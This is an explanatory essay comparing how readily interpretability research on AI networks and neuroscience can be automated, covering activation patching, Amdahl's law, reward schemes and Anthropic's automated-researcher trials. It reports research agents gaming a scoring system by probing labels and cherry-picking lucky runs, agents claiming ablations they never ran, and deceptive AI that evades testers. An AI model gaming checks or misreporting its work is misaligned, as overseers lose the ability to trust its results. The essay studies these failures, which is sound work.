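# Why studying artificial networks may be easier to automate than biological neuroscience

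## Networks, brains and what it takes to automate an experiment

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, which are learned from data rather than set by hand. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known example. Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, much as neuroscience explains an animal's behaviour by what happens inside its brain. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls reading (and perhaps rewriting) such "digital brains" digital neuroscience. Researchers can read, alter, copy and rerun a network at will, so some conclude that AI systems could take over this work well before they take over the study of brains. Judging that claim requires knowing roughly how networks and brains work, how researchers experiment on each, and which parts of an experiment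 a machine can do alone.

### Units, weights and activations

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* lists several such functions. A common one, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

A unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the sum is (0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 2) + 1 = 0.5, and the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.5 and the activation is 0. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.

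*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces the word "neural" to a simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943, but notes that networks for language no longer draw on it. Lecturers still compare networks to brains. In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, for example, Bunescu likens weights to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Brains and networks are similar enough that we can compare the methods used to experiment on them, though they may not compute in the same way.

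A language model has layers of units, and each layer passes its results to the next. The model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer then updates. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, explains that attention heads and blocks of ordinary units do the updating. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's, while a block of units works on each position separately.

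*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary circuit (a set of connected parts that together carry out one task) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The model ends with a score for every token it knows, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. Real circuits are much messier, in part because many units respond to several things that seem unrelated.

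### Recording and altering a brain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last a few milliseconds, which an electrode in the tissue detects as changes in voltage. The equipment must sample at least 20,000 times a second to capture the shape of a spike, according to Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*. The shape matters because one electrode usually picks up spikes from several neurons, and software uses the shape to assign each spike to a cell. This step, called spike sorting, misses some spikes and assigns others to the wrong cell.

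Electrodes also reach very few cells. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, inserted two probes with 1,536 channels each into the brains of mice and recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, estimate that one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 92,000 neurons. Recording all of them would take between 920 and 30,667 electrodes, depending on how many cells can be distinguished in the signal from each electrode. Inserting a device also kills cells. Kaszás and colleagues define a "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. It ranges from about 4 to 300 for rigid probes, and the lowest figure for any device in their survey is about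 1.5.

Calcium imaging covers many more neurons. Researchers engineer the cells to produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows in, which happens when a neuron fires, and film them through a microscope. Telliez, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Multiphoton Neurophotonics*, report nearly simultaneous imaging of up to about a million neurons. But most studies take only 1 to 30 frames a second, and the microscope can image less than a millimetre into the tissue. Calcium is also an indirect signal of firing. A burst of spikes shows up strongly, but an isolated spike may not show up at all.

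These gaps affect the findings. Siegle and colleagues compared electrode and imaging recordings from mice that had watched the same patterns, photographs and films. A larger share of neurons appeared to respond in the electrode recordings, while the responding neurons appeared more selective in the imaging. Both methods gave consistent results about which stimuli neurons preferred. *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* (Gao, 2026) lists such biases among the field's open problems: imaging favours the upper layers of the brain, and electrodes undersample small neurons. Neither method on its own measures how strongly one neuron acts on another, the counterpart of a weight in an artificial network.

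The oldest way to alter a brain is to lesion it. The experimenter destroys a piece of tissue and observes what the animal can no longer do. *A robust role for motor cortex* points out that damage from cutting and suction is hard to confine, because these methods can also harm deeper areas and nerve fibres that pass through the tissue. Optogenetics is gentler and reversible. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with light.

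Optogenetics has limited precision. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that silencing spreads about a millimetre in the mouse cortex, farther than the light itself, because silenced neurons stop driving their neighbours. When the light went off, activity rebounded above its normal level. Newer holographic methods aim light at individual cells with near single-cell precision, but *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* describes the accidental activation of nearby neurons as a critical limitation of these methods too.

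A harder problem is that the brain adjusts to what experimenters do to it. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) trained mice to detect faint patterns. Mice that lost their primary visual cortex did badly at first but regained much of the ability within about a week, while neurons died in the thalamus, a deeper region connected to the destroyed area. Other mice kept their visual cortex, and the researchers silenced it with light on scattered trials, which severely impaired performance. When the light stayed on for whole sessions, these mice largely recovered by the first full day, but the impairment returned when the scattered silencing resumed. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice rely on the visual cortex by default and switch to other areas when it is unavailable. An experimenter with only the lesion data could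 easily have decided that the area was dispensable. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* makes the more general point that any manipulation reconfigures the brain and moves it to a new state.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a network, or silencing part of a brain, to see what changes. In a network, the experimenter overwrites an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model. Activation patching is more selective: it replaces an activation with the value the same component takes on a different input, to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that neuroscientists have made some attempts at this kind of swap, but that it is often technically infeasible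 in a brain. Activation patching is routine in language models, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) still counts it among the field's foundational techniques.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate activation patching with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model continues with "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to find where the model handles the landmark. Ablating a component could spoil the answer for many reasons, because the activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. So the researcher runs the model on a second sentence that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replacing the activations at one layer with the saved Louvre values. The later layers compute their results from the replaced values, and the researcher compares the final scores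 of "Rome" and "Paris". The researcher then repeats the procedure for every other layer.

Let *d* be the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris", and suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 4 in the untouched Colosseum run and −4 in the Louvre run. If patching layer 5 brings *d* down to −2, the patch lowers *d* by 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75 per cent. If patching layer 20 brings *d* down only to 3.8, the change is 2.5 per cent. Layer 5 would then be a good place to look for information about the landmark.

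A result of this kind concerns only the difference between the two sentences, so a component that does the same work for both will not show up, however much the answer depends on it. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rome", replacing one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who patches one at a time will overlook both. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching in the opposite direction, with Colosseum values in the Louvre run, would find each of them but miss components that have to act together. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that an activation can matter to the output even if the component's own weights are not the source of the ability, since the component may be passing on what an earlier one computed.

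### The research loop

A single patching run or lesion is one step in a longer cycle. *Embodied Science* (2026) divides the cycle into hypothesis, experiment design, physical execution, interpretation and revision. When asking what can be automated, it helps to separate reading a result from judging it, so the steps used here are hypothesis, experiment, measurement, check and revision. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that a break anywhere in the cycle reduces the system to a tool, so each step has to be considered separately.

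To form a hypothesis unaided, a machine needs earlier results in a form it can read and a language precise enough that the hypothesis implies a measurement. "Layer 5 carries the identity of the landmark" is precise enough because it predicts what patching layer 5 will do. "The model understands geography" is too vague to test until someone specifies what would count against it.

To automate an experiment, a machine needs actions it can issue as code and a subject in a known state. Patching meets both needs. The inserted values vanish when the run ends, and the next run starts from the same weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a study that had found a "truth direction", a pattern of activation that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this pattern while the model processed false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between its verdicts on false and true statements, compared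 with 0.85 in the original study. The core of one such pass took only ten statements of code. An experiment on a mouse may require surgery and weeks of training before a computer can send any command. King observes that even in a laboratory full of robots, the hardware may fail to carry out a correct command.

To automate measurement, a machine must be able to read the results. An artificial network's activations and scores are already numbers. In biological neuroscience, voltage traces need spike sorting and fluorescence videos of cells must be converted into events, and any errors in these steps carry over into the machine's analysis.

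The check is the step most easily automated in a way that establishes little. A machine needs to test, without human judgement, both whether the experiment ran as intended and whether the result supports the hypothesis. Control runs can settle the first question. For the second, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, distinguishes mechanical feedback, in which a system refits its work to an internal metric, from validated feedback, in which it revises a hypothesis against something outside itself, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker. A system with only mechanical feedback can repeat the loop indefinitely without detecting that it is wrong. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) likewise argues that running experiments produces no scientific progress unless something checks, challenges or rejects the outputs. In the Colosseum example, a machine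 can easily count how often patching layer 5 changes the answer for fifty new pairs of landmarks, but counting alone can't settle whether layer 5 "looks up facts", because that is a matter of interpretation.

To revise a hypothesis, the machine must change it in light of the check. This requires telling a failed theory from a failed experiment, which King lists among the requirements for greater autonomy. The machine also needs to reset the subject, so that the next result differs only because of what the machine changed. It can reset a network by reloading it from a file, but it could not have reset the mice in the silencing experiment, because the effect of a day of silencing depended on the days before.

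### Three degrees of automation

Machines can take over part of this loop and leave the rest to people. At the lowest degree of automation, people collect the data and software analyzes it. Neuroscientists have used software this way for years, for example in spike sorting.

At a higher degree of automation, software runs experiments that people designed. A script that patches every layer in turn already does this. So does an agent, an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions without step-by-step instruction, if people have set its task. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes agents that run a series of experiments or a standard analysis, while human researchers still supply the initial hypothesis and take back control when the task ends.

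At the highest degree of automation, the machine chooses both the question and the experiments, and uses the results to decide what to investigate next.

Real systems can fall between these degrees. King's scale has six levels, one of which covers machines that select and run experiments after people have fixed the question and the set of possible actions. The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, worked roughly this way. It represented competing hypotheses in a logical language, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Experiments can therefore be automated even when they use living material. A yeast culture is cheap to replace and a robot can handle it, but neither is true of a mouse that has spent weeks learning a task.

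King allows that a system at a middle level of autonomy may make an important discovery while one at the top level produces trivial or mistaken work. Hours of unattended running are also a poor measure of how much of the research is automated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes asking who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who physically carries it out and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It also counts the human work before and after a run, such as building the apparatus, curating the data and confirming results by hand. A platform that moves its own samples and selects its own experiments may still depend on an expert to identify what it has made.

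## The argument from access, repeatability and speed

Interpretability researchers need no animals and no apparatus beyond computers, so much of the human work that surrounds a brain experiment has no counterpart in theirs. The case for automating their field first starts from that difference:

1. A researcher can record any value inside an artificial network and can set any value to something else.
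2. The network returns to exactly the same state after each experiment, and every copy of it is identical.
3. Software can start an experiment and read the result, often within seconds or minutes.
4. Artificial networks are therefore easier to study than brains.
5. An AI system can take over a research loop only if every step runs without human hands, live animals or long waits.
6. Every step in the study of artificial networks can run that way, but several steps in the study of brains cannot.
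7. AI systems can therefore take over the study of artificial networks sooner than the study of brains.

"Easier to study" (line 4) does not imply "easier to automate" (line 7), or the reverse. Yeast cells are far less readable than a network, yet King's robot Adam ran experiments on them. Networks were fully readable long before anyone automated their study. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people had historically done interpretability by staring at parts of a model to see if they made sense. These researchers had complete access, but a person still had to look at each part.

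### What Karnofsky argued and what others added

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky starts from the problem that testers may be unable to tell a safe AI system from one that is very good at deceiving them, because the two may behave identically. Digital neuroscience is one of his three main hopes for getting around this.

He describes several possible outcomes. In the failure scenario, digital brains keep getting bigger and more complex and stay "about as hard to learn from as human neuroscience", so nobody can build anything like a lie detector for AI. With "basic mind-reading", researchers can tell whether a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. With more advanced methods, they could follow the system's reasoning in detail, or edit the digital brain directly instead of retraining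 it.

His odds depend on how long researchers have before transformative AI, roughly AI that can automate and greatly speed up science and technology. If they have several decades, he expects them to achieve at least basic mind-reading. If they have less than a decade, he puts the chance at around 50/50. He thinks the more ambitious outcomes are less likely. These odds cover anyone learning to read digital brains by any means, and he doesn't separately estimate the chance that AI systems will do the work.

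Karnofsky's other two hopes involve AI systems. One is "limited AI", meaning systems that plan only for the short term, know only a narrow field or have modest aims. Such systems might be safe and still able to do large amounts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend. For example, a narrow system could help with this research without understanding human psychology well enough to manipulate anyone. He warns that the same systems might also be good at making AI more powerful. The other hope is that AI systems will check one another, including by examining each other's digital brains for signs of dangerous aims.

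Karnofsky argues that AI could do safety research and might help decode AI, but not that digital neuroscience will be easier to automate than ordinary neuroscience. He does not appeal to access or speed in the Cold Takes essay. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared artificial networks with brains. Leike and the computer scientist Chenhao Tan made the connection to automation.

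Leike compared access to a network's internals to having "perfect brain scanners". He also described an experiment in which one language model wrote explanations of another's units, and called it a glimpse of what automated alignment research could be like. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Tan's reasons are that most experiments need only a model and some computing power, that researchers can test many claims causally (by ablation, for example), and that software toolkits already exist.

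### Olah's advantages and the steps they free

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the ways in which artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. Each advantage also makes some step of the research loop easier to automate, though the essay does not discuss automation.

| Advantage | Difficulty in a brain | Step it frees |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs | Instruments reach a limited number of cells, and recordings are noisy | Measurement |
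| Researchers can read every connection and its weight | A wiring map does not give the strength of the connections | Hypothesis |
| Many units share the same weights | There are far more distinct cells to explain | Hypothesis |
| A computer can build an input that strongly excites a chosen unit | Experimenters have a limited choice of stimuli | Experiment |
| Researchers can switch off or edit any unit or weight | Methods such as optogenetics are less precise | Experiment |
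| Everyone can study the same network | Each animal has different neurons, and researchers soon lose access to them | Check and revision |

Olah notes that researchers often record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images. If they miss something, they can go back to the same units, which haven't changed. An automated system that records the wrong thing can therefore easily correct its mistake by running the model again.

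A machine with access to a network's weights can use them to form hypotheses. Olah says researchers willing to do the work can read algorithms directly off the weights. A map of a brain's wiring, by contrast, may not even show whether one cell excites or inhibits another.

Feature visualization, which builds an input from scratch, helps when researchers do not know what the possible explanations are. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or the way fur parts. A computer starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation. If only an eye appears, the unit probably detects eyes rather than whole heads. Olah acknowledges that the constraints researchers add to make the images legible also affect what appears in them.

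Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* gives three examples of editing artificial networks. One group removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating units. Another made a game-playing system blind to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact. A third rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced the new version into the model.

When researchers share a network, others can check their results. Olah and his colleagues all knew that one unit in the image network InceptionV1 detected cars, and anyone with a copy of the network could test that. A second AI system could test it too, which matters for the argument that checking takes little effort.

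The advantage from shared weights has shrunk since 2021. An image network can use the same detector at every position in a picture, so it has far fewer distinct units. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to study every one, while the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. But interpretability researchers have since turned to language models, and even the early and fairly small GPT-2 has about 300,000 units by Leike's count.

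Olah adds that experiments on networks do not hurt animals, and researchers do not have to wait for an ethics board. He also wonders whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. If people came to think so, some experiments on networks could also have to wait for ethics approval.

Access, repeatability and speed don't guarantee that researchers will understand what they record. Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that within a year or two people would know more about how models think than about how humans do, because "we can just do all the experiments we want." Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more careful in an interview with Wiblin the same year. Nanda said that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically, but "we just don't know what it means". Unlimited experiments help an automated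 system only if it can choose which ones to run and interpret the results.

### How much a slow experiment holds back a fast thinker

The argument from speed is easier to quantify. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that experiments are much easier on artificial networks than on biological ones, where they often require cutting into animals' brains. He also imagines future AI systems that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In biology, he argues, the physical world would slow such systems down, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and an animal experiment can take months.

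Let *e* be the share of a research loop that the experiment takes up, and let thinking (planning, writing code, analysing results) take up the rest. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and the experiment does not, the whole loop becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose a loop takes 100 days and thinking becomes 100 times faster. If the experiment takes 90 of those days, the 10 days of thinking shrink to 0.1 and the loop takes 90.1 days, which is 1.11 times as fast. If the experiment takes 5 days, the 95 days of thinking shrink to 0.95 and the loop takes 5.95 days, which is 16.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the loop would be no more than 1.11 times as fast in the first case and 20 times as fast in the second.

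The difference adds up when each experiment depends on the one before. Twenty loops in a row would take almost five years in the first case and about four months in the second. Running loops in parallel would produce more results in both cases but would not finish either chain sooner.

The shares of 90 and 5 per cent are only illustrative, and the experiment's share grows as thinking speeds up. In the faster loop, the experiment takes 5 of the 5.95 days, or 84 per cent. Computing time is then the main constraint, and even faster thinking would save little more time.

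A human reviewer limits the speedup just as a slow experiment does. Suppose human review of the results takes up 10 of the 95 days of thinking and does not get any faster. The loop then takes 5 + 10 + 0.85 = 15.85 days and is only 6.3 times as fast. Tan described a similar situation in late 2025, when agents could already run interpretability experiments on request and the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting their work.

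Amodei expects AI to speed up biology by far more than a factor of 1.11. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, in neuroscience as well as in medicine. His figure is higher because he does not assume that the AI systems would keep running the same experiments. They might invent better instruments, pursue many projects at once and find ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into a single year, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If he is right, automated research on brains could also move quickly, and the speed argument would still favor artificial networks, but by less than the calculation suggests.

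### The limits of access

Complete access to a network requires its weights, which the companies that build the strongest models generally keep private. Outsiders can send these models text and read the replies, but they cannot patch activations. In that respect, the models are less accessible to them than a mouse's brain, which they can reach with an electrode.

The companies' own researchers can study the weights of their closed models. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic found more than 30 million features (patterns of activation that seem to stand for single concepts) in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can do similar work on models whose developers release the weights, but their findings may not apply to closed models. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Story is Not the Science* that whether findings carry over to other models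 is a central open question in the field. The case for automation is therefore strongest inside a few companies, and outsiders can do little to check what those companies report about their own models.

Computing power also costs money, which limits how many hypotheses an agent can test, however fast it thinks of them. Leike told 80,000 Hours that his team had run its automatic explanations on every unit in GPT-2. Doing the same for the much larger GPT-4 would have been very expensive, and the explanations were not yet good enough to justify it. Amodei argues that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources, and encourages academics and independent researchers to work on it. Extra money can often shorten a single large experiment on a network by paying for more processors. A mouse laboratory can spend more to train more mice at once, but it can't make each mouse learn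 much faster.

The size of modern networks is a more serious difficulty. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and even GPT-2 has about a thousand times as many units. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, are at most about 3 per cent of the total. Being able to read every unit does not reduce the number to be explained. A worm could be easier to understand than a large language model, even though its neurons are harder to record. Karnofsky raises a version of this worry in his failure scenario, in which digital brains outgrow the methods for studying them.

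Supporters of automation can answer that a network's size is a reason to use machines. No team was going to label 30 million features by hand, and Anthropic used an AI system to help identify what they meant. Leike makes the same point about GPT-2, saying that nobody had ever hired people to go through all its units, because it would not have made sense. This reply deals well with the amount of labour, but it assumes that a large network breaks down into parts that a machine can explain more or less separately.

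Companies also replace their models within months. A mouse born next year will have the same brain regions as one born today, so neuroscientists can build up knowledge of the species over decades. A new language model has new weights, and a unit that detected one thing in the old model may do something else in the new one. Researchers can keep old networks for as long as they like, and Olah's colleagues built up a shared stock of thousands of InceptionV1 units that they understood fairly well. But people mostly want to know about the models currently in use, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis on each new model. Automation should make that kind of work easier, but repeating an analysis is not yet routine. Bai and colleagues examined 30 interpretability projects by people and AI agents, and more than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility.

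Some neuroscientists object instead that networks are not what they want to understand. In a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand brains either. A neuroscientist in the audience, who described the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), agreed, but wrote that people who mainly care about intelligent systems have tended to leave for AI research, while those who stayed want to understand animals. For those who stayed, automating the study of networks first would be useful mainly if the results also helped explain brains. Amodei expects that they will, because he thinks the same basic questions apply to trained networks of simple units, whether biological or artificial.

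## The argument from cheap checking

The other main argument for automating interpretability is that, for many questions about a network, software can check quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. An experiment on a network may take seconds, but that speed is little help to an automated researcher if a person must then spend a week deciding whether to believe the result.

An easy check lets people accept results they did not produce and have no time to reproduce. Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. Another program can catch that error by comparing the claim with the code.

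The check also provides a reward for training AI systems to do research. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A check that costs a fraction of a cent can score a million attempts, far more than a panel of experts could.

A check that is good enough for judging human work can still be a poor training target. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1 bad result in 100. A researcher who submits one bad result will almost certainly fail the check, but an agent that submits 1,000 will get about ten through, and training will then reinforce whatever those ten have in common.

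### Research that experiments or proofs can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they can measure progress with a single number, such as a score for how well a language model predicts text. In sciences like biology, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the data, but they can keep going back to experiments or proofs to settle them. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith calls this kind of work conceptual research, and thinks humans have a weak record of judging it.

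He concludes that research with empirical feedback or formal proof, which includes much interpretability work, is the best candidate for automation. One of his examples is a study that traced circuits inside a language model and then altered features to test the explanation. He expects such work to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or neuroscience, but he too sees better access and faster experiments as advantages.

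Some readers of the essay objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on concepts. One of them looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals after neurons release them, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure again. The conflict is resolved only when someone notices that one of the experiments rests on a false assumption about what it measures. An automated laboratory that only repeated measurements would confirm both figures and attribute the difference to the messiness of biology.

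Carlsmith can answer that his categories depend on how people test an idea, not on how much thought it took to come up with it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its predictions. Likewise, anyone who suspects that the assumption about the signalling chemicals is wrong can probably design an experiment to show it.

The objector's reply is harder to answer. People can usually verify a flaw that an AI system points out in an analysis, but they have nothing to verify when it reports that nothing is missing. Interpretability has the same problem. Anyone can test the claim that layer 5 carries the identity of a landmark by patching layer 5. The claim that no other part of the network matters is much harder to test, because patching can miss components that have backups.

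### Rewarding an explanation for being useful

In March 2025, Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed turning interpretability into a problem with a score. The scheme in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* would reward an explanation for helping someone predict what the model will do, without having to settle whether the explanation is true.

An AI research agent writes an interpretability method, which is a program that examines a model's weights and activations and stores its findings in a reusable form, such as a list of features or a circuit. A second AI agent, the execution agent, then attempts tasks that require predictions about the model, both with and without the stored findings. The research agent earns a reward if the findings improve the predictions or reduce the computation they need. Since it never sees the tasks that determine its reward, it has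 to discover something about the model that is useful in general.

In symbols, the reward is

*R* = Eₜ [ *R*ₜ ( Eₓ [ *I*(*x*, *t*, *v*) ] ) ].

Here *I* is the method, *v* is what it stored after examining the model, *t* is a task, *x* is an example of that task, and E is an average. The formula averages the method's results over the examples of a task, scores that average with the task's rule *R*ₜ, and averages the scores over all tasks. In the detailed procedure, *R*ₜ depends on the gain in performance and the computation saved. It does not count the computation used to produce *v*, because every task uses the same findings.

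One proposed task is to predict which example in a set would improve a model most if the model trained on it. Researchers can find the right answer by training a copy of the model on each example separately and measuring the improvement. This takes a lot of compute, but they have to do it only once, however many methods they test.

Suppose the execution agent picks the best example in 60 per cent of trials without the findings and uses 100 units of computation. With the findings, it succeeds in 70 per cent of trials and uses 40 units. If the reward is the gain in accuracy plus a tenth of the share of computation saved, the method's reward on this task is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. If its reward on a second task is 0.04, its average reward over the two is 0.10.

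The weighting in such a rule can change which method wins. A rival method that leaves accuracy unchanged but saves 90 per cent of the computation would score only 0.09 on the first task. If the rule gave the saving full weight instead of one-tenth, the rival would win 0.90 to 0.70. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* concedes that the scheme may work only with a precisely tuned penalty for computation, and that the tuning could require too many resources.

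A suitable task has to meet three conditions:

1. The behaviour is expensive to predict by running the model, since otherwise the findings have nothing to save.
2. A prediction is cheap to check.
3. Knowledge of the model's internals could, at least in principle, speed up the prediction.

A few unsuitable tasks would do little harm, because software can discard those that can't be checked easily and the others only slow training. The proposal estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough for separate training, validation and final test sets.

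The training target cannot be an AI judge's verdict. Many questions about behaviour, such as whether a reply is manipulative, have no mechanical scoring rule, so researchers often ask a language model to grade the replies. A research agent trained against such a grader would learn the grader's biases instead of facts about the network. This rules out training on one of the most important safety tasks, finding the situations in which a model would behave badly, because a judge has to recognise the bad behaviour. Researchers could still apply a finished method to that task, but nobody knows how far they could optimise with it before it began to exploit the judge.

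Suppose the training succeeds and produces methods far better than those people have developed. The proposal gives probabilities for the level at which progress would then stall for a year:

| Level reached | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete translation of the network into concepts that people use | 5% |
| Circuits, features or similar parts that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
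| A collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that only optimise inputs and outputs, and beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

The first two rows, in which people would learn something general about the network, add up to 40 per cent, as do the next two, in which the reward rises with little or no understanding. A commenter on the post similarly argued that the scheme might well automate research into something, but does not require the findings to make sense to a person. The person who replied accepted that the output might not be interpretability in the current sense, but defended the word because the method has to work from the weights and a second agent has to be able to use the findings without retraining. Rewarding shorter findings as well might make the less insightful results less likely.

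*Prospects for Alignment Automation* forecasts, with 66 per cent confidence, that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this requires AI that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, a range informed by the evaluation group METR. Going from 40 to 1,000 hours takes between four and five doublings, or roughly 1.3 to 3.2 years, so much of the forecast's range comes from uncertainty about how long the research tasks are. The forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, so even if it is right, someone still has to construct tasks and rewards that work.

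### Two trials on problems with a score

Two trials at Anthropic come closest to the proposal. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

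(result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result).

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that reaches 75 per cent recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours), at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

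The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 result did not come from an independent test. They also found three tricks that the researchers had not predicted. One was to work out a correct label by changing a single answer and watching the score. Another was to train models from many random starting points and keep whichever happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, they also noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model.

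In a fairer test on new datasets, the best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent had to write up its method before it saw any result, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor,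 and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

On each benchmark, a method is scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which, unlike an ordinary average, is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Much of the gap could still remain, as in comparison runs on sycophancy, where the complete system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of it.

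The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations chosen in advance. The caution is justified because language models grade some of the benchmarks. Nobody trained the agents on those grades, but the agents searched for methods that raised them. This is a milder form of the problem that led *Prospects for Alignment Automation* to rule out AI judges.

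Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

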